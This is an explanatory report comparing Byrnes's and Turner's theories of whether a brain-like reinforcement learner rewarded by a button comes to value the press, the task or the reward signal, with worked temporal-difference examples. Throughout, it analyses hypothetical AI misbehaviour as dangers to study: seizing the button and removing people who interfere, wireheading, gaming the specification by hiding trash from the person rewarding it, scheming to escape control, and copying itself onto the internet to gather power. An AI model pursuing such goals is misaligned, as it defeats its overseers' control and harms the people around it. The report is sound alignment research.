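# Whether a brain-like learner rewarded by a button comes to value the button itself

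## The button, the reward signal and what a learner could come to want

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from a number called the reward. In the *Introduction* to their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define it as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". That describes the problem a programmer sets, but AI safety researchers disagree about whether it also describes what the trained program ends up wanting. Anyone who hopes to control a capable machine by rewarding it needs an answer, because a machine that wants its reward will act differently from one that wants its task done as soon as the reward and the task can be separated.

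In this report, a "brain-like learner" is one that works roughly as the human brain may work. It builds a model of the world, learns from reward which things are good, makes plans to get them, and keeps learning as it acts.

Suppose a robot of this kind drops a piece of trash in a bin, and a person who sees this presses a red button on the wall. The button sends current down a wire to the robot, where a number changes from 0 to 1. That number is the reward signal. The robot can see the bin, the person and the button through its camera. This example combines details from two sources. The trash and the button come from *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner. The button's place on the wall comes from *Reward button alignment* (2025) by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety. Byrnes reaches a rather different conclusion from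 Turner about what the robot will want.

### How the robot learns

The *reward function* is whatever turns events into the reward signal. In a chess program it might be a line of code that returns 1 for a win. In the robot the code only reads the wire, so the person at the wall decides what gets rewarded.

Two other parts of the robot come from learning. The *world-model* represents how things are and what would follow from an action, for example that trash falls when the gripper opens, or that people who are watching sometimes walk to the wall. The *value function* rates how good a thought, plan or situation is. Reward comes at a particular moment, after something has happened, while value depends on what is expected to happen. Carrying trash towards the bin brings no reward, but it can have high value because of what usually comes next.

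*Planning* uses both the world-model and the value function. For each plan it considers, the robot works out the likely consequences with its world-model and rates them with its value function, then chooses the plan that rates best. The reward function plays no part until the robot has acted, when the reward that did or did not arrive corrects the value function. The robot can therefore reject a plan that would bring plenty of reward if its current value function rates that plan poorly.

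The usual rule for the correction is *temporal-difference learning*, which moves each value estimate towards the reward received plus the value of what came next:

V(now) ← V(now) + α × [reward + γ × V(next) − V(now)]

Here V is the value estimate, α sets how large each correction is, and γ (at most 1) discounts later rewards. The error, in square brackets, is the gap between what the robot expected and what it got. Suppose each round has three situations: the robot carries the trash, the trash is in the bin, and the person's hand is on the button. Then the reward of 1 arrives and the round ends. If every value starts at 0, α is one half and γ is 1, the estimates change as follows.

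| | Carrying the trash | Trash in the bin | Hand on the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After round 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The situation closest to the reward gains value first, and the value then spreads to earlier ones. After many rounds all three estimates approach 1 (with γ a little below 1, the earlier ones settle slightly lower). So a robot that has always seen the bin, the hand and the reward in the same order ends up rating each situation highly, and the ratings alone don't show what it would do if the events no longer occurred together.

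A real brain-like learner's thoughts also combine many concepts, rather than falling into three separate situations. When the reward arrives, it may be thinking of the trash, the bin, the person's arm, the click of the button and the colour of the wall. *Credit assignment* is the process that determines which of these concepts or actions gain value. In Turner's example, the taste of a bite of pizza sets off reward in the brain, and credit assignment then has to pick out the thoughts and decisions responsible, from "the pizza shop is nearby" to the motor routine that raised the slice.

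### The picture of the brain behind the question

Byrnes's theory divides the brain into parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. As Byrnes explains in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), a part that learns from scratch starts out useless to the animal, with outputs no better than chance, and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. Its learning rules and large-scale wiring are innate, but it has to learn everything it knows. Byrnes puts more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, in this category and calls these parts the Learning Subsystem.

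The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which has innate reactions and supplies the reward. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes gives a deliberately oversimplified example: a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards high social status, so similar learning machinery develops very different habits. The Steering Subsystem has no access to common sense. It can react to a sweet taste or a looming shape, but debt, popularity and soy sauce are concepts in the learned part, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them.

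That split matters for the robot because the concept of a tidy room sits in a learned world-model that nobody wrote, while the reward comes from a simple mechanism outside it. The person at the wall cannot attach value to the concept directly, and can only press the button at the right moments and leave the rest to credit assignment. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes the same problem for programmers of a brain-like AI. Their source code would have a slot for the reward function and they could put anything in it, but no one knows what to put there to get a machine that cares about people.

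The theory is contested. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among its likely supporters, but expects strong disagreement from most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, who hold that the cortex has innate modules for particular jobs. Byrnes says most neuroscientists have never posed the question in these terms. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic essay by a researcher who has worked on similar ideas since 2016, calls the theory "far from validated in its details". But the essay cites supporting evidence, such as a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. Even if the theory is wrong, engineers could still build a robot on this plan and would still have to ask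 what it wants, but experiments on rats and people would be a poorer guide to the answer.

### Four things the robot might want

A chain of events leads from the trash to the reward signal, and the robot could come to care about any link in it. It might want the trash in the bin, the button pressed, current in the wire whatever its source, or the signal at 1 however it gets there.

"Want" here means want for its own sake. Byrnes gives the contrasting example of walking upstairs to fetch a sweater, where the climb is purely a means. A robot that wants only the button pressed will still put trash in the bin every time, as long as that gets the button pressed, so on an ordinary working day it behaves just like a robot that cares about tidiness.

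Telling them apart requires a forced choice, and Turner proposed offering the agent either reward without the task or the task without reward. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it both gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task. In the pizza case, such an agent would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. The table extends this test to the whole chain. In each row, the robot can have either one link on its own or all the others without it.

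| What the robot wants | The option it takes | The option it turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Task done | The trash goes in the bin. Nobody presses the button, the wire stays dead and the number stays at 0. | The trash stays on the floor. The person presses, current flows and the number goes to 1. |
| Button pressed | The person presses the button, but its contact is broken. The trash stays on the floor, the wire is dead and the number stays at 0. | The trash goes in the bin. A battery on the wire supplies the current and the number goes to 1. Nobody touches the button. |
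| Wire live | A battery sends current down the wire, but the plug is out at the robot's end and the number stays at 0. The trash stays on the floor and nobody touches the button. | The trash goes in the bin and the person presses the button with the broken contact. A line of code sets the number to 1. The wire is dead. |
| Signal high | A line of code sets the number to 1. The trash stays on the floor, nobody touches the button and the wire is dead. | The trash goes in the bin, the person presses and current flows. The plug is out at the robot's end and the number stays at 0. |

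A robot with only one of these wants takes the left-hand option in the row for that want and the right-hand option in the other three. If a robot has several wants, its choices would show which of them outweigh the rest.

The first and last rows are versions of Turner's test. The middle rows distinguish a robot that wants the number from one that wants the button, which the original test cannot do. If the robot that wants the button can have either a press with no trash in the bin or trash in the bin with no press, it takes the press. The press brings reward, so the robot meets the definition of a reward optimizer even if it doesn't know the number exists. Turner's wording allows this, since an agent can qualify without any explicit representation of reward.

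Turner's later follow-up to the essay makes the test stricter. A system must choose reward without the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. This behavior must come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on demonstrations of doing so. The system must also try to influence the signal itself, for instance by rewriting the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. A robot that tricks the person into pressing could still qualify while caring only about the button.

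The follow-up also separates reward optimization from *specification gaming*, in which an AI finds an unintended way to produce results that earn reward. A robot that sweeps the trash under a rug, where the person cannot see it, is gaming the specification. It might do this because it wants the button pressed or because it has learned to like a floor that looks clean, so the behaviour does not reveal which of these it wants.

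In all these choices, the robot has to understand the options, since one that does not know about the broken contact will expect the usual result. Its choice may also change over repeated trials, because a brain-like learner keeps correcting its values. If pressing the button stops bringing reward, the value of a press will start to fall.

### Wireheading, and why the button does not count

*Wireheading* means triggering one's own reward signal directly, bypassing the events that normally cause it. The name comes from self-stimulation experiments, in which researchers placed a wire in an animal's brain and let the animal switch on the current. The robot would be wireheading if it wrote a 1 into its own memory or clipped a battery to the wire.

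Wanting the button pressed is not wireheading. Readers of Byrnes's post repeatedly confused the two, and Byrnes replied that the desire is no more a wireheading motivation than "wanting to eat when hungry". Eating leads to reward in the brain, and a press leads to reward in the robot, but both desires are for something in the outside world. Byrnes wondered whether "big red button" would have been a less confusing name than "reward button".

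The distinction holds even if the robot shoves the person aside and leans on the button all day. It has then abandoned the task and is collecting reward, but its goal is still the button press. If offered the battery instead, it would have no reason to accept, except as a means to more pressing. Byrnes thinks such a robot probably would not also want reward for its own sake, though he does not rule it out.

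To want the reward signal itself, the robot also needs an *explicit belief about reward*, meaning a concept in its world-model of that signal and what causes it. Credit assignment then has to give that concept value. The robot can form a concept of a wire more easily, because the wire runs along the wall in plain view.

Byrnes also grades the desire by strength. A learner with a *weak wireheading drive* wants more reward signal, other things being equal, while one with a *strong wireheading drive* wants it no matter what it has to give up. Byrnes says nearly all people have the weak kind, because they like to feel good but care about other things too. Turner suggests in a footnote that most people, given a choice between pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without pizza, would probably take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. That choice is compatible with a weak drive and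 doesn't place them in the bottom row of the table, because it shows only that pleasure outweighs a slice of pizza. To show a strong drive, they would have to choose the pleasure over anything at all, including a friend's life.

The textbook framework leaves little room for wireheading. Sutton and Barto's slides for *Reinforcement Learning* place the computation of reward in the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. The boundary between agent and environment is therefore the limit of the agent's control, and the circuit that sets the robot's reward is outside the agent even though it is inside the robot's casing. A robot that learns to rewrite its reward violates the assumption that defines this boundary.

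### Which kind of learner

Much of the argument between Byrnes and Turner comes down to what sort of learner each has in mind. *Policy-gradient training* is a family of methods that adjust a policy, the part of a program that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. In the simplest version, the program acts, receives a total reward R, and changes its parameters θ like this:

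θ ← θ + α × R × ∇ log π(action | situation)

The last term is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable, and the reward sets how far to go in that direction. If the robot learned this way, a button press after the trash went in would make the grasping, turning and releasing more likely next time. The rule does not require the robot to represent the button, predict the reward or compare plans. Some versions, including the widely used PPO, also train a value estimate, but they use it to steady the updates, not to choose actions.

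The brain-like learner consults its value function at every step of its planning. Engineers call this arrangement actor-critic, in which one part proposes or acts and another evaluates. With a world-model, the learner can rate a plan it has never tried, such as walking over to the wall. It also keeps learning for as long as it runs, whereas a language model's knowledge, according to Asterisk, is fixed once training ends.

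In the discussion under *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes suggested that Turner was probably thinking mostly of methods like PPO. Turner's essay partly supports this, since according to a note added in 2023 it addresses policy-gradient methods. But Turner expects similar conclusions for many learners that use a world-model, and suspects that the deciding factor is how much of the computation goes into searching through options at the moment of choice. The difference in which learners they mean therefore explains only part of their disagreement.

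There are three main positions on what the robot would come to want. Byrnes holds that a brain-like learner, with the right set-up, will want the button pressed. Turner holds that reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it, so a robot rewarded for tidying will mostly come to care about things like trash in bins, and only secondarily, if at all, about reward. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. On that view, a capable robot would go after the signal itself.

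Byrnes thinks his view and Turner's are compatible. He reads Turner as denying that every learner rewarded by a button must end up wanting the button, and he says his own claim is only that a builder who wants a learner to want the button can make that happen.

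## The view that the learner will want the button pressed

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes describes how to make a brain-like learner want the button pressed. He calls the scheme "a terrible plan", because a sufficiently capable learner with this desire would try to seize the button and get rid of anyone who might interfere. That danger arises only if the method works, and a common view in AI safety is that builders cannot count on that because of *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue what its reward function rewards and not some accidental by-product of training. Byrnes shares this worry in general but considers the button an unusually easy case.

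### Why the press gets the credit

Byrnes argues that credit assignment will easily attach value to the button press, because the press is a conspicuous event in the outside world that always comes immediately before the reward. He contrasts it with things people might prefer a powerful AI to want, such as helpfulness or a practical technology for emulating human brains on a computer. No single sight shows that a robot has been helpful, and brain emulation doesn't exist yet, so it cannot have come just before any reward.

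A small example using the temporal-difference rule shows the effect. Each round has two situations, the task done and the press seen, and each press brings a reward of 10. The values of both situations start at 0, and there is no discounting. The learning rate is 0.5, so each correction covers half of the gap between what the robot expected and what it got. After round 3 the person stops pressing, and the robot does the task twice more without reward.

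| | Value of the task done | Value of the press seen |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: task, press, reward | 0 | 5 |
| Round 2: task, press, reward | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Round 3: task, press, reward | 5 | 8.75 |
| Round 4: task only | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| Round 5: task only | 1.25 | 8.75 |

The first three rounds follow the pattern that *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes, in which the error gradually spreads back from the rewarded situation to the ones that predict it. In the last two rounds, which matter more for Byrnes's case, the task loses half its value each time nothing follows it. The press keeps all of its value, because no press has occurred and the rule has nothing to correct. If the person then pressed the button twice for no reason, the value of the press would rise to 9.38 and then 9.69, while the value of the task would stay at 1.25. The value of the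 press therefore does not depend on a task coming before it.

If the person had kept rewarding the task every time, both values would have approached 10. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) explains that, without discounting, the value of a situation has to equal the value of the next one plus any reward received on the way. The difference in value between the task and the press therefore has to come from rounds in which one happened without the other, or from the learner having had only a few rounds.

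Ordinary use of the button would supply both. Suppose the person notices only half of the trash that the robot puts away. The value of the press still approaches 10, while the value of the task fluctuates around 5. Or suppose the person presses for a different job each time. This is closer to Byrnes's plan, which is to promise the learner a press for whatever the person wants done. After ten different jobs, the press is worth 9.99 and no job is worth more than 5, because the robot has seen the press ten times and done each job once.

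Delay also widens the gap. In one of Byrnes's examples, the person waits a year between the end of the work and the press. In this simple version of the rule, value moves back one situation per round, so with a hundred distinct situations between the work and the press, the work would still be worth 0 after a hundred rounds. The robot could still do the work purely as a means to the press, as long as it understands that one leads to the other.

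### What the builder has to arrange

One condition of Byrnes's prediction is that the robot experiences a few presses. Telling it that the button exists is not enough, because the reward is what corrects the value function, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them, not by learning that they exist.

The robot also has to see the button presses, through a video feed if necessary. Otherwise, it perceives nothing between the task and the reward that it could credit for the reward.

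Other sources of reward have to be weak or absent. A builder might have given the robot a curiosity drive, which rewards it for seeing new things. If seeing something new gave a reward of 12 and a press gave only 10, the robot might wander off to explore. Byrnes suggests keeping such rewards well below the reward for a press. To be safer still, the builder could switch them off and reset the value function to zero before the first press, to erase any preferences the robot had already learned.

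The robot should understand the world reasonably well before the button rewards begin. Byrnes imagines it first spending time in a closed training environment with YouTube videos and similar material. A robot that already has the concept of a person pressing a button can attach value to that concept, whereas a robot fresh from the factory would receive a patch of red pixels and a moving shape, and would come to value something in those pixels.

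Finally, the person should build up a record of pressing the button when promised. This affects the world-model more than the value function. A robot may want a press very much and still not tidy if it doubts that tidying will bring one. Byrnes quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains that such doubts could be reasonable, because the operator may change his mind, raise the standard, or fail to notice that the AI has done its part.

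Of the conditions, the reset has the least support from the human case. It assumes that a builder can erase what the robot likes while leaving its knowledge and abilities more or less intact. Byrnes thinks the loss of ability need not be serious. But nobody can reset a person this way, so there is no evidence from addicts or anyone else of what a mind is like afterwards. Some useful habits of thought, such as checking a plan for mistakes, may persist in people because they have worked before, and a reset might remove such habits along with the tastes.

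### Why a few presses might be enough

An obvious worry about this recipe is that reinforcement learning usually needs enormous amounts of practice. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which needed its reward millions of times. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random settings with no knowledge except the rules. It played against itself, and its only reward came at the end of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), it reached superhuman play in chess after about 20 million games and trained on about 44 million in all.

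Byrnes replies that this is a limitation of AlphaZero and not of reinforcement learning in general. People did not need millions of attempts to reach the moon. They expected success to bring good things, such as status and secure jobs, and worked out systematically how to get there. Similarly, someone who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant does not need to practise going back. They can book a table and work out which bus to take while the road is closed, although neither step has led to that meal before.

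The comparison is stronger because AlphaZero had to learn more from its games than the robot has to learn from reward. Like the robot, AlphaZero plans, and since it has the rules, it can work out exactly what position any sequence of moves leads to. But even searching 80,000 chess positions a second, it cannot follow most lines of play to the end of the game. It has to stop partway and estimate who is winning, and it needed millions of games to learn to do this for a vast range of positions. The robot has to learn only that one familiar kind of event is good. It can work out how to bring that event about from its world-model, which it can build by watching and predicting, without any reward.

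One commenter on the essay thought that animal training contradicted this view. A trainer who wants a dog to walk on its hind legs usually has to reward many small steps towards it, a method called shaping. Byrnes answered that trainers need shaping only because dogs don't understand English. If they did, the trainer could offer a treat for walking on hind legs and the dog would try. People can tell an AI that understands language what will earn a press, so the presses don't also have to teach it the task.

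The number of presses needed depends on how fast the value function learns. With the learning rate of 0.5 in the example, one press brings the value halfway to 10. With a rate of 0.01, three presses bring it to only 0.3, and reaching the halfway point takes 69. A slow learner might still become devoted to the button if the builder has reset everything else to zero, because 0.3 is then its highest value. If the robot kept its old tastes, a few presses would have much less effect. So the claim that a few presses are enough depends either on fast learning, as plainly happens when people eat a good meal, or on a reset that can't be done to people.

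### The comparison with addictive drugs

Byrnes's favourite illustration is that the button is an addictive drug for the AI. A person or an animal given a few doses will want more. The argument would normally move on to experiments in which animals and people stimulate their own brains, but the analogy can be examined by itself first.

This view has some basis in learning theory. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* calls it well established that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, carries an error signal like the one in the temporal-difference rule, though it adds that recent work has challenged the simple version of this idea. Cocaine and many other addictive drugs raise dopamine levels, so they may act directly on the brain's system for assigning value.

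But the comparison also fails at this point. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) describes a model of addiction by the neuroscientist David Redish in which a drug produces a positive error that learning can never cancel. Each dose registers as better than expected, however much the user already expects, so the drug's value keeps rising. With the button, the error shrinks as the robot learns. In the example, the first press was 10 better than the robot expected, the second 5 better and the third 2.5 better, and the value levels off at 10. If every press instead carried an error of at least 2 that no expectation could remove, the value would rise by at least 1 each time, without limit.

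An ordinary reward button is therefore more like food than like cocaine in Redish's model. Byrnes's main conclusion still holds, since people do want food and will plan ahead to get it. But the drug comparison wrongly suggests that the desire for a press will grow until it crowds out everything else. Whether a button worth 10 dominates depends on how much the robot's other rewards are worth, which is the condition about rival drives again.

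One commenter thought the analogy to drug addiction understated the danger. Drugs tend to make addicts less capable, which limits what they can do to get more. Under a well-designed reward function, an AI that earned more reward would become more capable, so it would have less reason to hold back.

### Hiding the button

If the robot comes to want the button pressed because it sees the presses, the builder can try hiding them. Byrnes raised this possibility in an earlier essay, *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?* (2025), written as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist. He calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on what an outside observer could see, and he uses "scheming" to mean pretending to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control.

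Two stories in the essay show why it matters whether the learner can see what delivers the reward. In one, a machine hands you a cookie whenever there is a wispy cloud overhead. You come to want the cookies, not the clouds, and if you could open the machine and take them, you would never think about clouds again. In the other, someone has secretly put a radio-controlled device in your brain's reward system. They watch you through a one-way mirror and press a button whenever you look at a wispy cloud. Nothing you can perceive comes between the cloud and the reward, so you end up liking to look at wispy clouds. The optimist and the pessimist agree that in both stories the learner credits the reward to whatever conspicuous thing came just before it. The optimist accepts that an AI that can see a person pressing the button will want to grab the button or force the person to press it.

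To get the second result, Byrnes imagines an AI that sends emails. As soon as it presses "send", the operators pause it, read the email and decide on a score. They then deliver the reward immediately as they restart it, so that from the AI's side the reward arrives at the moment of sending. Byrnes compares this to the satisfaction of swallowing food when hungry. The equivalent for the robot would be to freeze it just as the trash lands in the bin, press a button in another room, and switch it back on.

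In the worked example, hiding the press removes the middle situation. The task now leads directly to the reward of 10, so its value rises to 5, 7.5 and 8.75 over three rounds, the same values the press had before. The press gets no value because the robot has never seen one. If someone later offered this robot a press without the task, it would have no particular reason to accept.

The value the task gains this way is no more permanent than before. If the person stops rewarding the task, its value halves each time, from 8.75 to 4.38 and then 2.19, just as it did when the press was visible. The difference is that with the button hidden, the robot has no other valued event to turn to. It might later find out about the button, though. In a second version of the cloud story, the experimenter comes out from behind the mirror and explains everything. The optimist says you wouldn't immediately stop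 wanting to look at clouds, but he is less sure about the long run.

Hiding the button also doesn't guarantee that the robot will value the task the person had in mind. The person rewards what they believe has happened, so the robot can come to value sweeping trash under a rug if that fools them. In the discussion under *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes says he expects such a learner to value seeming to complete the task, and to learn that getting caught misbehaving is bad, rather than that misbehaving is bad, as its builders hoped.

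The *Self-dialogue* considers how such an AI might regard human feedback. The AI might care about the feedback explicitly, care only implicitly (for example, by disliking the kind of cheating that an observer could recognise, without ever thinking about observers), or not care at all. By the end, both speakers find it implausible that the AI would not care at all, and they regard implicit caring as the best realistic outcome but still a very bad one. Byrnes therefore rejects the hidden button too. He expects the AI to try to get a copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather power on its behalf.

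### Addicts who want to stop

One commenter challenged this view using the drug analogy. The commenter observed that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. A clever AI might likewise come to see its craving for the button as foreign to its other goals and try to remove it.

Byrnes replied that addicts want to stop because they have many other innate drives, and the drug interferes with what they have learned to care about through those drives. His recipe removes the other drives in advance. He compares the result to clinical depression, in which music, friends and curiosity lose their appeal, except that the button press would still strongly motivate the learner.

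This is a good answer for a robot that has nothing else to care about. But it makes human addiction no longer evidence for what the robot will do, because human addicts still have their other drives. People with those drives sometimes act against a reward. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of alcoholics who take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and opioid addicts who take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. He describes them as in effect editing their own reward function to agree with their value function. A robot with a strong curiosity drive and a few old tastes might do something similar to its button. Byrnes's reply therefore becomes weaker the more reason there is to leave a learner some other drives, perhaps because it needs curiosity to go on learning.

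### Other buttons and other ways of pressing

The same commenter noted that some addicts look for an even better drug, and suggested that the robot might generalize from the button in a strange way. It might pursue things that resemble a press, or the internal state that a press produces.

Byrnes's answer depends on the learner continuing to learn. Suppose the robot starts to want other red buttons pressed. It presses one, no reward comes, and the robot is disappointed. For example, if a second button started with a value of 8.75 because it looked like the first, three presses without reward would lower its value to 4.38, 2.19 and then 1.09, while the real button would keep its value. Byrnes thinks the commenter was picturing an AI that is deployed after training with its values fixed. His learner would soon discover that only the real button satisfies it. *Reward Function Design* makes the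 general point that resembling something rewarded helps only until the learning algorithm picks up on the differences.

This correction works well for buttons that do nothing, but not for a new button that the robot builds and wires to its own reward input. Pressing that button does bring reward, so the correction makes the robot like it more. Byrnes agrees that this could happen, and relies on the robot having no access to its own reward channel. Correction also comes too late if the robot's first mistake is irreversible, such as modifying itself.

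"Wants the button pressed" could mean several different desires. During training a person always pressed the button, so the robot has had no chance to learn whether the person matters. Byrnes finds it hard to say what a robot with great power would do. It might force people to press the button over and over, or drug them until they wanted to. It might instead be satisfied with building a machine to press the button, or with making many more buttons, each connected to the robot. His argument explains why the robot would come to value the press rather than the task, but it doesn't determine which features of a press the robot would care about.

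### Value that stays with earlier events

Another commenter asked what else the value function would come to assign high value to. Temporal-difference learning gives value to whatever leads up to a reward, so the robot might come to value the sight of the person walking towards the wall. It might also come to value something more general, such as gaining knowledge, because knowledge usually helps it earn presses. The commenter was mainly unsure whether an AI that reflected on its own values would endorse only the presses or keep these other things as well.

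Byrnes's own account of learning somewhat supports this doubt. In the *Self-dialogue* he says that things start to seem good when they tend to come just before reward, even if the connection is imperfect. His example is the urge to take out his phone and see whether anyone has liked his jokes on social media. The urge persists even though usually nobody has.

The worked example also shows a tension in Byrnes's recipe. The task lost its value only because the robot did it and no press followed. But Byrnes wants the person to build up a record of keeping promises, and if the person always keeps them, the robot never does a task without getting a press. If it does the same job every day and always gets its press, the value of the job rises towards 10 and stays there. Varying the jobs helps, as does the robot's occasional failure to earn a press. Neither does much to lower the value of knowledge,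 which is useful for almost every job and so is usually followed by a press. Blocking, an effect in which an event that already predicts the reward leaves little credit for others, may limit how much value the jobs and knowledge gain.

A robot with some leftover value of this kind would still want the button pressed. But the leftover value does count against Byrnes's stronger assumption, in his examples of putting such a learner to work, that it will care only about the button press. A robot that had tidied the same room for years, with the button pressed every time, could also have come to like a tidy room.

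## The view that reward shapes thinking and is not the goal

Byrnes's prediction depends on what the robot sees just before the reward arrives, while Turner looks at what the robot was thinking and doing when it earned the reward. Turner makes two main claims in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which grew out of conversations with the alignment researcher Quintin Pope. He predicts that deep reinforcement learning, the kind that trains large neural networks, will not produce agents whose main goal is the reward signal itself. He also argues that reward alters the program and "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Turner says that most practitioners read a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is, so that a reward of 1 for trash in the bin means that trash in the bin is worth 1. He thinks this reading is usually a mistake.

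Policy-gradient training illustrates his point. The reward only sets how far each update moves the program's parameters, and the program need never receive it as an input. Whether the updated program cares about reward depends on which of its computations the updates have strengthened.

### The pizza and the cognition-updater

In the pizza example, the diner is thinking about friends, the shop and the slice, so credit assignment strengthens those thoughts. Turner then supposes that the diner had instead been thinking that the pizza would be very rewarding, or that eating it would activate the brain's reward circuitry. The taste would set off the same reward, but credit assignment would correctly pick out the thoughts about reward, and the diner would become more inclined to act in order to get reward.

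Turner accepts this as a real path to wireheading. But its most direct version requires a diner who already makes decisions for the sake of reward, and Turner sees no reason to expect the diner to think that way at the start. Even this diner had to think about the shop door to walk through it, so some of the credit would still go to thoughts about the world.

Turner suspects that the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests pleasure, so he replaces it with "cognition-updater". The person at the wall now presses a cognition-updater button whenever the robot puts trash in the bin. If the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it, it can predict that a press would trigger credit assignment, which would strengthen its decision to press and make it press even more in future. Turner asks why it would want that, since its past updates have strengthened thoughts about trash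 and pressing the button would not put any trash in the bin.

Pope adds in a footnote that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. He counts that as seeking power rather than reward, though the behavior might look the same to the person at the wall.

The new name, "cognition-updater", works well for a policy-gradient learner, because reward only updates that kind of learner. In a brain-like learner, the update also changes the ratings the robot uses to plan. Such a robot could seek a button press because it rates presses highly, without any wish to be updated. The new name makes this motive easy to miss.

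An obvious objection is that a robot might think early in training that putting trash away leads to reward, and that training would then strengthen this thought. Turner replies that a robot tidying a blue room could equally well think that putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, and training would strengthen that thought too. Since people don't worry that the robot will come to value blue walls, Turner asks why they should single out thoughts about reward.

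This reply is fair for the number inside the robot, which the robot cannot see and has no early reason to think about, but poor for the button. The wall is blue whether or not the robot tidies, so a learner that compares good rounds with bad ones will soon find that the colour doesn't predict the reward. A visible button press, however, happens exactly when the reward comes.

### Why the convergence theorems do not settle the matter

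Some theorems in reinforcement learning seem to contradict Turner. They guarantee that, under certain conditions, an algorithm will converge on an optimal policy, meaning one that collects as much reward as possible. If the robot's training met those conditions, the robot would end up seizing the button whenever doing so yielded the most reward.

Turner's example is *value iteration*. This algorithm keeps a table with a value for every possible situation and sweeps through it again and again, updating each entry as follows:

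V(situation) ← the highest value, over all actions, of [reward + γ × V(next situation)]

Suppose that cocaine gives a single reward of 100 and is twenty steps away, while staying at home gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ at 0.95, staying at home is worth 20. The cocaine's value moves back one step per sweep and shrinks by 5% each time, so after about twenty sweeps it reaches home as roughly 36. The best policy is then to set off for the cocaine. Turner argues that if reward were guaranteed to become your goal, your own learning algorithm could force you to become a drug addict.

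Value iteration gets this result because its table covers every situation, including those the learner has never been in, and it is given the reward for each. A robot in a room has no such table and learns an action's reward by taking it. Turner observes that an AI which tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, so real agents won't explore like that, and they need not explore wireheading either. He concludes that the theorems don't apply to them "even in spirit".

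What a policy-gradient robot learns depends heavily on which actions it happens to try. Suppose the robot chooses each round between tidying, which earns a reward of 1, and pressing the button several times, which earns 10. It gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. The learning rate is 0.5, and the robot starts with a 1% chance of choosing the button. Each time it tidies, tidying becomes slightly more likely. After a hundred rounds of tidying, the chance of choosing the button has fallen to about 0.5%, even though the button earns ten times the reward. Choosing the button once at the start would instead have raised that chance from 1% to more than 99%.

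This robot has roughly an even chance of finishing the hundred rounds without trying the button. If its chance of trying the button had started at one in a million per round, it would need about a million rounds to have an even chance of trying it. The theorems are right about the long run, but training may end before the robot tries a sufficiently unlikely action. Turner's argument is therefore only as strong as the assumption that the robot rarely tries the button by chance.

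### What Turner concedes

Turner agrees that if the AI hits the button while exploring early in training, credit assignment would make it more likely to do so again. He advises keeping the button away from the AI until the AI can predict what pressing the button would do to it, and compares this to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib.

Turner also thinks that some people care about reward for its own sake, a few of them strongly. He calls this the strongest remaining evidence against his view, since humans are probably reinforcement learners in the relevant ways. He expects generally intelligent agents to value reward too, but only secondarily and relatively weakly, because he thinks those values will form after others have. He says he holds this model weakly. The human evidence is also hard to interpret, because people plainly want pleasure, and Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure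 relates to the brain's error signal, though he thinks the two are different.

More important for the button, Turner also concedes that if an agent trains on many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens only its own narrow routines, while all of them could strengthen thoughts about reward. The ten jobs in the earlier example had this effect, so the press ended up worth far more than any one job. Turner replies that a varied curriculum selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities. That is true of the agent's behavior in training, but it doesn't show which motive would produce that behavior.

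Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argues that training will favour reward-seeking because it scores best. Turner makes a similar reply to him, saying that seeking anything that reliably accompanies reward gets the same advantage.

### Which learners the essay covers

Much of Turner's essay reads as a claim about reinforcement learning in general. He added the note limiting it to policy-gradient methods on 18 September 2023, after an exchange with Gwern. Gwern had asked in what sense a program that searches through future moves fails to optimize reward. Turner agreed that a search does optimize reward if it scores each line of play by its actual reward. He did not accept that this was true of AlphaZero as a whole, which gets much of its strength from a learned evaluation of positions.

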